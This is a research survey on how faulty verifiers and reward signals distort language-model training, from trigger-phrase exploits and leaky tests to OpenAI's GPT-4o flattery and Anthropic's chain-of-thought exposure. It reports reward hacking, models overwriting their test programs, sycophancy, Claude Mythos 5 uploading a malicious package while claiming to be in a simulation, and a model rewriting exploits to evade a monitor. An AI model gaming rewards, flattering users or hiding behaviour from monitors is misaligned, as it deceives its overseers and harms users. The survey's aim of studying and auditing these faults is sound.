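|---|---|---|---|---|---|
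| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain answer matcher. It also changes how GRPO normalises credits, so some of this gain may not come from correcting errors. The judging model did worse than the matcher in every case, which fits the finding that false positives do more harm.

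The gains were much larger with artificial errors. In one test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The uncorrected model ended below its untrained score of 20.3%, even though J was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35). The analysis by Rad and colleagues doesn't predict this, so the uncorrected run may have had other problems that inflated the benefit of the corrections.

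Neither correction can repair errors that depend on the question. Suppose half of the answer keys are wrong. The verifier accepts every right response to questions with a correct key and rejects every right response to the others, so the average false-negative rate is 50%. The forward correction then credits every accepted response with +0.5 and every rejected one with −0.5. On questions with a wrong key, it still rewards the wrong answer in the key and penalises the right one. To avoid this, designers would need a separate error rate for each question, which amounts to knowing which keys are wrong.

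Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half of the keys wrong and gave it the true error rates. They also tested four other modifications of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO. None improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on correct keys. On the database queries, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples, and one scored significantly lower than it did with plain GRPO.

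Correcting the verdicts or keys themselves doesn't require an estimate of the error rates. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, rechecking every rejected response with TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Rechecking doesn't help when the key is wrong, because the second verifier uses the same key. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the only remedy that worked for wrong keys was to find them and remove or correct them.

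## Automatic checkers whose errors a model can learn to trigger (2025 and 2026)

A verifier's error rate can rise during training even if the verifier itself never changes. For example, a verifier might judge every response correctly, except that it always accepts responses with a certain feature, such as a stock phrase. Suppose that before training, 1% of the model's responses have the feature, and all of those are wrong. Of the other 99%, 30% are right. In total, 70.3% of responses are wrong, and the verifier accepts only the 1% with the feature, so an audit finds a false-positive rate of 1/70.3, or about 1.4%. The Youden index J is 0.986, and random errors at that level would barely slow learning. The last column of the table shows what happens if training raises the share of responses with the feature to 99%, while 30% of the others are still right.

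| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the feature | 1% | 99% |
| Measured reward | 0.307 | 0.993 |
| True accuracy | 0.297 | 0.003 |
| False-positive rate | 1.4% | 99.3% |

This outcome isn't inevitable, because a right answer earns the same reward as the feature. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the known result that, when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, full optimisation leaves the odds between any two accepted responses to a question unchanged. If every question had the mix above, the feature would stay at 3.3% of accepted responses (0.01/0.307), and true accuracy would approach 97% with a weak penalty.

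The feature can take over only if training can increase it more easily than it can increase right answers. That is plausible if one phrase works on every question, while each right answer takes a separate calculation. Also, on questions the model never solves, only the feature earns a reward.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in a verifier for arithmetic. The problems were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could record true accuracy alongside the reward at every step. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new problems.

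The planted errors included

- random errors, which accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejected 20% or 50% of right ones;
- a format rule, which rejected right answers if the response contained a common symbol for displaying formulas;
- a tolerance rule, which accepted wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the right one;
- a trigger word, "Certainly" or "python", which made the verifier accept any response that contained it.

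The table gives the share of correct responses on 500 new problems.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Format rule | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Tolerance of 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Trigger word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Trigger word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

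Random errors and the format rule mostly caused what Egashira and colleagues call delay, meaning that accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level. The format rule did little damage because the model could learn to avoid the symbol. The term "delay" understates one result. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

The tolerance rule and "Certainly" led to a plateau. With the tolerance rule, the false-positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50, so nearly every response earned a reward of 1 and learning stalled. Accuracy at the plateau may also overstate how much the model learned. Before training, the Qwen model solved 20.6% of problems at the sampling temperature used in training, but 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes its choices less random.

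"Python" caused a collapse. The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then usually worked through the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a program they could not run and made up its output. In one example, the made-up result was −33.054, when the correct answer was 79.637.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

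Egashira and colleagues measure how a trigger relates to correct behaviour by its conditional advantage, which is the average credit that responses containing the trigger would have received with a perfect verifier. For instance, if one of four responses to a question is right, it gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A phrase that appears in the right response and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of 0.58 on that question, while a phrase that appears only in wrong responses has −0.58.

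They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Before this training, the model already used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its responses. These four runs illustrate the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
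| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working and led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but usually died out if they were rare. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and the model learned to solve the problems without it. Each phrase was tested in only one run, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

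The average error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the tolerance range, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the true value or only below it. This verifier made strictly fewer errors on any given set of responses, but training against it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. If a verifier accepts answers that are somewhat too high but none that are too low, a model that calculates imprecisely gets more reward if its answers tend to be too high.

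A verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, even though its false-negative rate started close to 1 and its J therefore started close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive text that caused the language detector to make errors. By contrast, training could collapse even when the verifier started with a very low false-positive rate and a J close to 1.

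The main results held with two other training algorithms, with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They differed for a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. That model never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger had no effect, but the tolerance rule made it collapse at all but the smallest tolerance. The harm a verifier causes can therefore depend on the model being trained. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and when it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it.

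### Wrong answers that work on many questions

By this pattern, the feature in the opening example would probably die out, because it starts at 1% and is always wrong. Li and colleagues identified a condition that can reverse this outcome. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every answer's exact probability. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

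Before training, false positives made up 12.8% of accepted responses. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%.

If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one of the 64 problems, that answer earns no reward on the other 63, so training makes it less likely on those. Because the same parameters produce the answers to all the problems, this also makes it less likely on the problem where it is accepted. If the checker accepts the answer on every problem, nothing makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

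The average of 16.0% depends heavily on one bad run out of ten, and the median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the false-positive share rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average. Widely shared errors ended up more common than isolated ones at every learning rate for which training was stable, but whether they grew beyond their initial level depended on the learning rate. The network had about 100,000 parameters, and nobody has yet tested the explanation on a language model.

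### Leaky test suites

If the explanation does carry over, errors that differ from task to task should do less harm than a trigger that works everywhere. Incomplete tests for programs produce errors that differ in this way, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless for the next. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of incomplete tests in a preregistered study, which fixed its main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

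Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One version of the training rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the larger kind of test suite, the models trained on the original tests were 0.20 points behind. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. But both kinds of training improved held-out scores by only about two points, so a loss of more than a third of that gain is still within the interval. The result is also an average across tasks. Held-out tasks whose own tests were leaky improved less than the others in this model, but more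 in a second model.

The share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter of the runs to 15.2% in the last. The reward could have made them more common, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive credit went to programs that the larger test suite rejected.

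These programs had little in common that training could reinforce. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so the leaky tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the models already made, without introducing new ones. Zhang also found no growth in 800-step runs with two other small models. For one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, the test for growth would have missed a rise of about four points more than half the time.

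### Judging models

A language model used as a judge can have weaknesses that can be exploited on every question. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. When researchers trained a model against a susceptible judge, 94.26% of the model's outputs became one such opening phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the habit was established within about 170 steps. The other five did not collapse, so chance evidently affects whether a model finds the weakness.

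Training a model to judge answers doesn't necessarily prevent a policy from exploiting its errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a fine-tuned judge that wrote out its verdicts. Its rewards stopped tracking true accuracy near step 450, much as a learned reward model's do when a policy overoptimises it. In the same study, the policy did not exploit a verifier that only classified answers as right or wrong.

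In some training environments, the model can alter the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which eight models could overwrite the program that tested their work, and two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the exploit, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of these six began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. For the two models that learned the exploit without such examples, true reward only plateaued.

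### Checks that cover part of the target

A model can also exploit a verifier that ignores part of what the designers want. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of access-control decisions. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model must name the features that explain the decision. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the researchers could compute exactly which features were relevant. The true score rewards explanations that name the relevant features and leave out the others.

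One faulty verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers that score, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one response late in training, it named eight features when three were enough. The model's measured score reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

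Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for warning signs that designers could measure before training. The main one was selection error, the probability that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. It was 0.208 for the verifier that encouraged padding. A verifier that checked only the allow-or-block decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. It caused a different failure, in which almost every response earned full marks from the start, so 137 of 150 training steps had no effect.

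Selection error therefore has to be combined with other evidence. A short trial run can show whether rewards quickly become uniform. The direction of the errors also matters, because at the same selection error, verifiers that overrated explanations did more damage than those that underrated them. The padding verifier lowered the true score relative to exact training in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven. The size of the loss varied for reasons the researchers could not explain.

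### What remedies can achieve

The training record alone doesn't show which accepted responses are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this with the kind of argument that Everitt and colleagues used for the robot in the shower. If the verifier accepts responses A and B, the record is the same whichever of them is wrong, so making B rarer could help or do harm. A person who reads the responses and notices that B is empty adds information from outside the record, which counts as an audit in the theory.

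Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses and using the results to correct each update. They report that the correction reversed a decline in accuracy in a language model whose reward was rising. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for wrong responses.

A penalty for moving away from the original model uses no information about correctness, so it can't reliably distinguish correct responses from errors the checker accepts. In the multiplication experiment, a strong penalty kept isolated errors at their initial share when training would otherwise have reduced them. True accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

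Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with an exact one. Where the faulty verifier alone had made performance plateau, using the exact one every tenth step meant that learning was only delayed. For the trigger that had made performance collapse, this schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing the decline required the exact verifier every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and contributed no gradient, so the model learned from the exact verifier alone. If exact checks take a lot of resources, needing them for half of all steps removes much of the benefit of a less demanding verifier.

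*A hardened judge.* In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for inputs that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. The mean number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and hardening prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge on two datasets. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few very bad runs had raised the original mean. A new search still found inputs that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The study used only one pair of policy and judge, and a more capable policy might find the remaining weaknesses.

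*Repaired tests.* Zhang located leaks before training by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. The share of false positives in this audit tracked the share during training (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives, although some of these false positives come from faults in the larger test suite. In this experiment, better tests mainly made the training reward more accurate and did little to improve the model's ability. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

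The number of errors a repair removes is a poor guide to which repair to make first. Li and colleagues used a checker that accepted two wrong answers to each multiplication problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. Removing the shared answer led to a true accuracy of 98.7%, while removing the same number of problem-specific errors led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The measured reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a designer could not have seen the difference in accuracy from the training curves.

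Stronger models may help to audit weaker ones. In Zhang's tests, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read small models' programs without running them. When shown a correct program and a wrongly accepted one, they rated the correct one higher about 89% to 96% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so only 62% of the time for programs it had written itself. Another model did about as badly on the same programs, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lower rate is likely due to a stronger model's mistakes being harder to spot rather than to favouring its own work.

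### Effects beyond the exploited task

Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to exploit rewards in production training environments also became misaligned more broadly, behaving in ways that conflict with their designers' intentions. Zhang suggests that this spread depends on the exploit resembling cheating. The wrong programs in the leaky-test study looked like honest attempts, so that study neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's finding.

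Correcting the reward may stop a model from exploiting a verifier without removing its ability to do so. Zhang cites an experiment in which training on true correctness reduced the rate of exploitation to 3%, but the model kept the capability. Such a model could therefore exploit a similar weakness in another verifier.

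## Faulty reward signals in released models, and how they were found (2025 and 2026)

In most of the controlled experiments above, researchers had a better score to compare with the training reward. Developers of commercial models often lack such a score, and they train on many rewards at once. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have published accounts of several faults that affected released models. In the two cases from OpenAI, the usual metrics looked normal, and the first evidence came from people who had used the models.

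### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores each response during training using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

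The updated GPT‑4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. User ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

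Each change had looked beneficial individually, but changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. For example, if a flattering answer originally scores 0.3 less than a candid one, and each of three changes raises its relative score by 0.12, the flattering answer is still 0.18 behind after any one change but 0.06 ahead after all three. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has a strength of 0.1, full optimisation divides the odds of flattery by about 6 with one change and multiplies them by 1.8 with all three.

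OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because its metrics also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they shared any bias towards flattery. A short trial also can't show whether people still value agreeable answers after relying on them for months.

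The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither post reports a training run without the user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown.

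### Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The reward that led OpenAI's models to mention goblins was meant to encourage ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select. The personality's instructions called for playful language. In an audit of the training data, OpenAI compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

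OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but it would take at least 21 to produce this percentage. If each dataset were equally likely to favour or disfavour the creature words, at least 16 out of 21 would favour them only about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance.

OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but during training the model's mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. One would expect this if the same parameters control word choice in both settings. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of a rare word multiplies its probability by about the same factor under every prompt, so a training step that raises the rate from 1% to 2% under one prompt could also raise it from 0.01% to 0.02% under another.

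Later training could spread the habit. OpenAI reused model-written responses as examples for supervised training, and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also too common, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

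No standard metric drew attention to the habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

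When goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI broke them down by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as with all other settings combined. OpenAI therefore examined how it had trained the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction that discourages mentioning goblins. The instruction suppresses the words but leaves the learned preference in the model's parameters.

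### Wrong answer labels and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes some training problems that had incorrect labels. In the published example, a triangle has an area of 24 cm², but training gave a higher reward for the answer 48.

The model seems to have memorised the wrong answer while still being able to work out the right one. In its reasoning text, it derives the correct answer, 24, several times but keeps writing 48, suggests that a demon has possessed it, and finally submits 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often observed it on problems with an incorrect label. Anthropic doesn't report how many cases had another cause, or how many wrong labels led to thrashing.

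Two techniques for examining the network's internal activity support this explanation in the triangle example. An attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it, linked the answer to a feature that promotes "48". This feature was already active during the problem statement, before any calculation. An activation oracle describes internal activity in words, and its output included "the standard answer is 48".

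Reward curves can't reveal this fault, just as they can't reveal the wrong answer keys described earlier. Anthropic found the thrashing by reviewing training data, and discusses it in a chapter on the model's possible welfare because the text resembles distress. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5. A feature associated with panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, but this doesn't measure how common thrashing was, because the feature was also active in many long calculations without any expressed distress.

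Anthropic's account of the behaviour doesn't include a fix for the wrong labels. The company saw no such distress in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. A memorised answer to one geometry problem may well be harmless, but thrashing reveals a wrong label only if the model resists it. Had the model adopted the wrong answer without conflict, its reasoning would have contained no warning.

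Where the conflict does appear, auditors could search for transcripts in which the reasoning repeatedly reaches one answer but the response gives another, then check the labels of those problems by hand. This works only as long as the reasoning text reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Reasoning text exposed to the reward

Developers also read a model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Rewards that depend on this text can make it less informative. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass the checker 40% of the time, cheating always passes, and each pass receives a reward of 1. If the reward function also deducts 1 when the reasoning mentions cheating, honest attempts average 0.4, open cheating averages 0 and cheating without mentioning it averages 1. Training then favours silent cheating, which someone reading the reasoning would miss.

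In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Opus 4.6 system card had already reported a separate error, which exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training. All of those episodes involved simulated requests for long reports on topics related to misuse.

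It is unclear what the models learned from this. Anthropic initially thought it plausible that the larger error affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The blogger thezvi (2026) discusses the company's August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On his reading, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially reduced how well others can monitor the model's reasoning, as reflected in its SHADE-Arena results, but sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful.

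SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete an assigned harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 26% of cases, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. Exposure to the reward may not explain the difference. In February Anthropic suggested other explanations, including supervised training on reasoning written by earlier models, and the August report estimates that only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes were affected.

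Such an error is not visible in the reward, because code that reads too much text still returns an ordinary score. Anthropic itself found the exposure and then kept finding more. The August estimates are 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to thezvi, these are lower bounds. He doubts that the problem is fully fixed, since Anthropic has previously believed it had removed almost all sources of exposure. Webull, a brokerage that also summarised the report, writes that new controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%.

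In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, criticises Anthropic for letting the problem recur. It argues that the smaller error in Opus 4.6 should have led Anthropic to change its process before training Mythos Preview. More broadly, it worries that developers plan to rely on such measurements to decide whether far more capable systems are safe.

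Redwood doesn't treat these errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's risk report didn't rely much on the reasoning text. One Redwood researcher also guesses that the accidental exposure isn't the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He thinks a larger cause is that Claude models don't sharply separate reasoning from output, so rewards for the output also shape the reasoning.

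The reliability of this text mattered in a later incident, when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. But the environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. Investigators therefore couldn't take the stated belief at face value.

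### Reading what the reward function receives

Redwood Research suggests a simple check for exposed reasoning, which is to read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the probability that n random samples include at least one affected episode is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this formula to Anthropic's estimates.

| Exposure of reasoning text | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples include a case | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
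|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 93.5% | 110 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 75.6% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 23.7% | 1,109 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18.1% | 1,497 |
| Opus 4.6, separate error reported in February | 0.01% | 1.0% | about 30,000 |

A reader with 100 samples would almost certainly have found the fault in Mythos Preview, and probably those in Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but would probably have missed the ones in Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. If a fault appears in a small share p of samples, a reader needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. The share for the February error is an upper limit, so the true chance of detecting it may be even lower.

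The formula assumes that the reader recognises the fault. If readers notice only half of the affected samples, the chance of finding the fault in Opus 4.7 falls from 76% to about 50%. Readers also need to know that the reward shouldn't have access to the model's reasoning, or they have no reason to report it. Redwood believes that the reward for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, also had this access, apparently because Anthropic's priorities about avoiding it were unclear.

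Auditors are more likely to find rare faults if they sample from every training environment instead of purely at random. Suppose a company trains on 1,000 environments, and a fault affects every episode in one small environment that supplies 0.01% of all episodes. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would have a 9.5% chance of including an affected one, while a sample of one episode from each environment would always include one. Redwood also suggests focusing some audits on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

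For exposed reasoning, a program can do much of the work:

- Take a random training episode and compute its reward.
- Change the reasoning text, but leave the rest of the episode as it was.
- Compute the reward again and check whether it has changed.

A program could repeat this test on 30,000 episodes far more easily than a person could read them. If a judging model helps to compute the reward, the score may vary on identical input, so auditors first need to measure that variation. They also need to make changes to the text that could affect the score. For example, if the reward function deducts points only when the reasoning contains the word "cheat", replacing one neutral passage with another will not reveal that the reward depends on the reasoning.

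Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that a process to catch such environments before training would have taken one person about two weeks. It describes these estimates as speculation from outside the company. A check before training may miss environments that developers add later, so checks during the run are still needed.

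### Comparing rewards on similar outputs

Reading samples can reveal that a reward function receives the wrong input, but it is less useful when the input is right and the score is slightly biased. A reader who sees a goblin mentioned in one highly rated response has no reason to suspect the reward. OpenAI found the pattern by comparing many responses to the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty did not distort the result.

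Smaller biases take more comparisons to detect. Suppose a word raises the reward by 0.05 on average, and the difference in reward between two responses to the same task otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.5. About 800 pairs then give an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a bias half as large would take four times as many pairs.

Responses with goblins may have scored higher on average because they were more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to favour, and not because of the word itself. Auditors can test this by changing only the creature word in a response and scoring both versions. If the score drops when "a little goblin in the code" becomes "a little fault in the code", the word itself affects the score. Otherwise, the word probably accompanies a style that the reward favours, and filtering it out could leave other tics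 in place. The raccoons and pigeons in the training data make this explanation plausible, though OpenAI reports no test with edited responses. Laboratory studies of rater bias have used similar pairs that differ only in formatting.

Auditors also have to decide which features and rewards to test. OpenAI could test for goblins because users and staff had already noticed them. If auditors test many reward signals for the same word, one may stand out by chance. If each of 20 unbiased signals has a 1.3% chance of standing out, at least one will do so 23% of the time. In OpenAI's case, the signal that stood out belonged to the personality with two thirds of the goblin mentions, which makes coincidence much less likely.

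### Keeping a measure out of training

Designers can audit a reward to learn what it favours, but they still need an independent measure of the resulting behaviour. GPT-4o's offline tests weren't part of the reward, but they missed the flattery because they didn't cover it. Testers did notice something, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight because they were subjective. Mythos Preview's most concerning early behaviour also appeared when Anthropic's staff used the model internally, rather than in its evaluations.

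Anthropic tries to keep its measures independent by separating them into layers. It never trains directly against its training monitors, behavioural audits or monitoring of deployed models. When one of these reveals a problem, the company builds a simple fixed test that reproduces it and uses that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a different source. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitors and audits still influence training indirectly, since their results determine which problems the company tries to fix.

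Anthropic also tested how much its training monitor misses by running a key component of it on realistic examples of models exploiting a reward. The component detected about 90% of the exploits often enough that Anthropic would rate them a severe issue if they arose in training. It often missed an exploit in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that a judging model accepts it.

Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite exploits that the monitor reliably caught. After a single attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every exploit still counted as severe. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the exploits fell below the threshold. Training against the monitor would apply similar pressure over many more attempts, so fewer alarms could mean that the model had got better at avoiding detection.

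Independent tests can catch a fault before release if they cover the affected behaviour. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used transcripts that began with misbehaviour written in advance, followed by an honest report of it. The model was supposed to learn only the report. In supervised training of this kind, each turn of a conversation has a weight, and the loss is

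weight of turn 1 · loss on turn 1 + weight of turn 2 · loss on turn 2 + ...

The model uses a turn with a weight of 0 as context but doesn't learn to write turns like it. According to the August report, as quoted by thezvi, a bug gave every assistant turn in these transcripts a weight of 1, so the model also learned the misbehaviour.

The training loss included the bad turns, so it couldn't reveal the error, but separate tests showed a decline. When given the start of a harmful passage, the model continued it about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable stage, and it also did worse on harmlessness and sycophancy. Fixing the bug corrected most of the behaviour, but Anthropic restarted training from a point before the faulty data to keep the remaining problems out of the released models.
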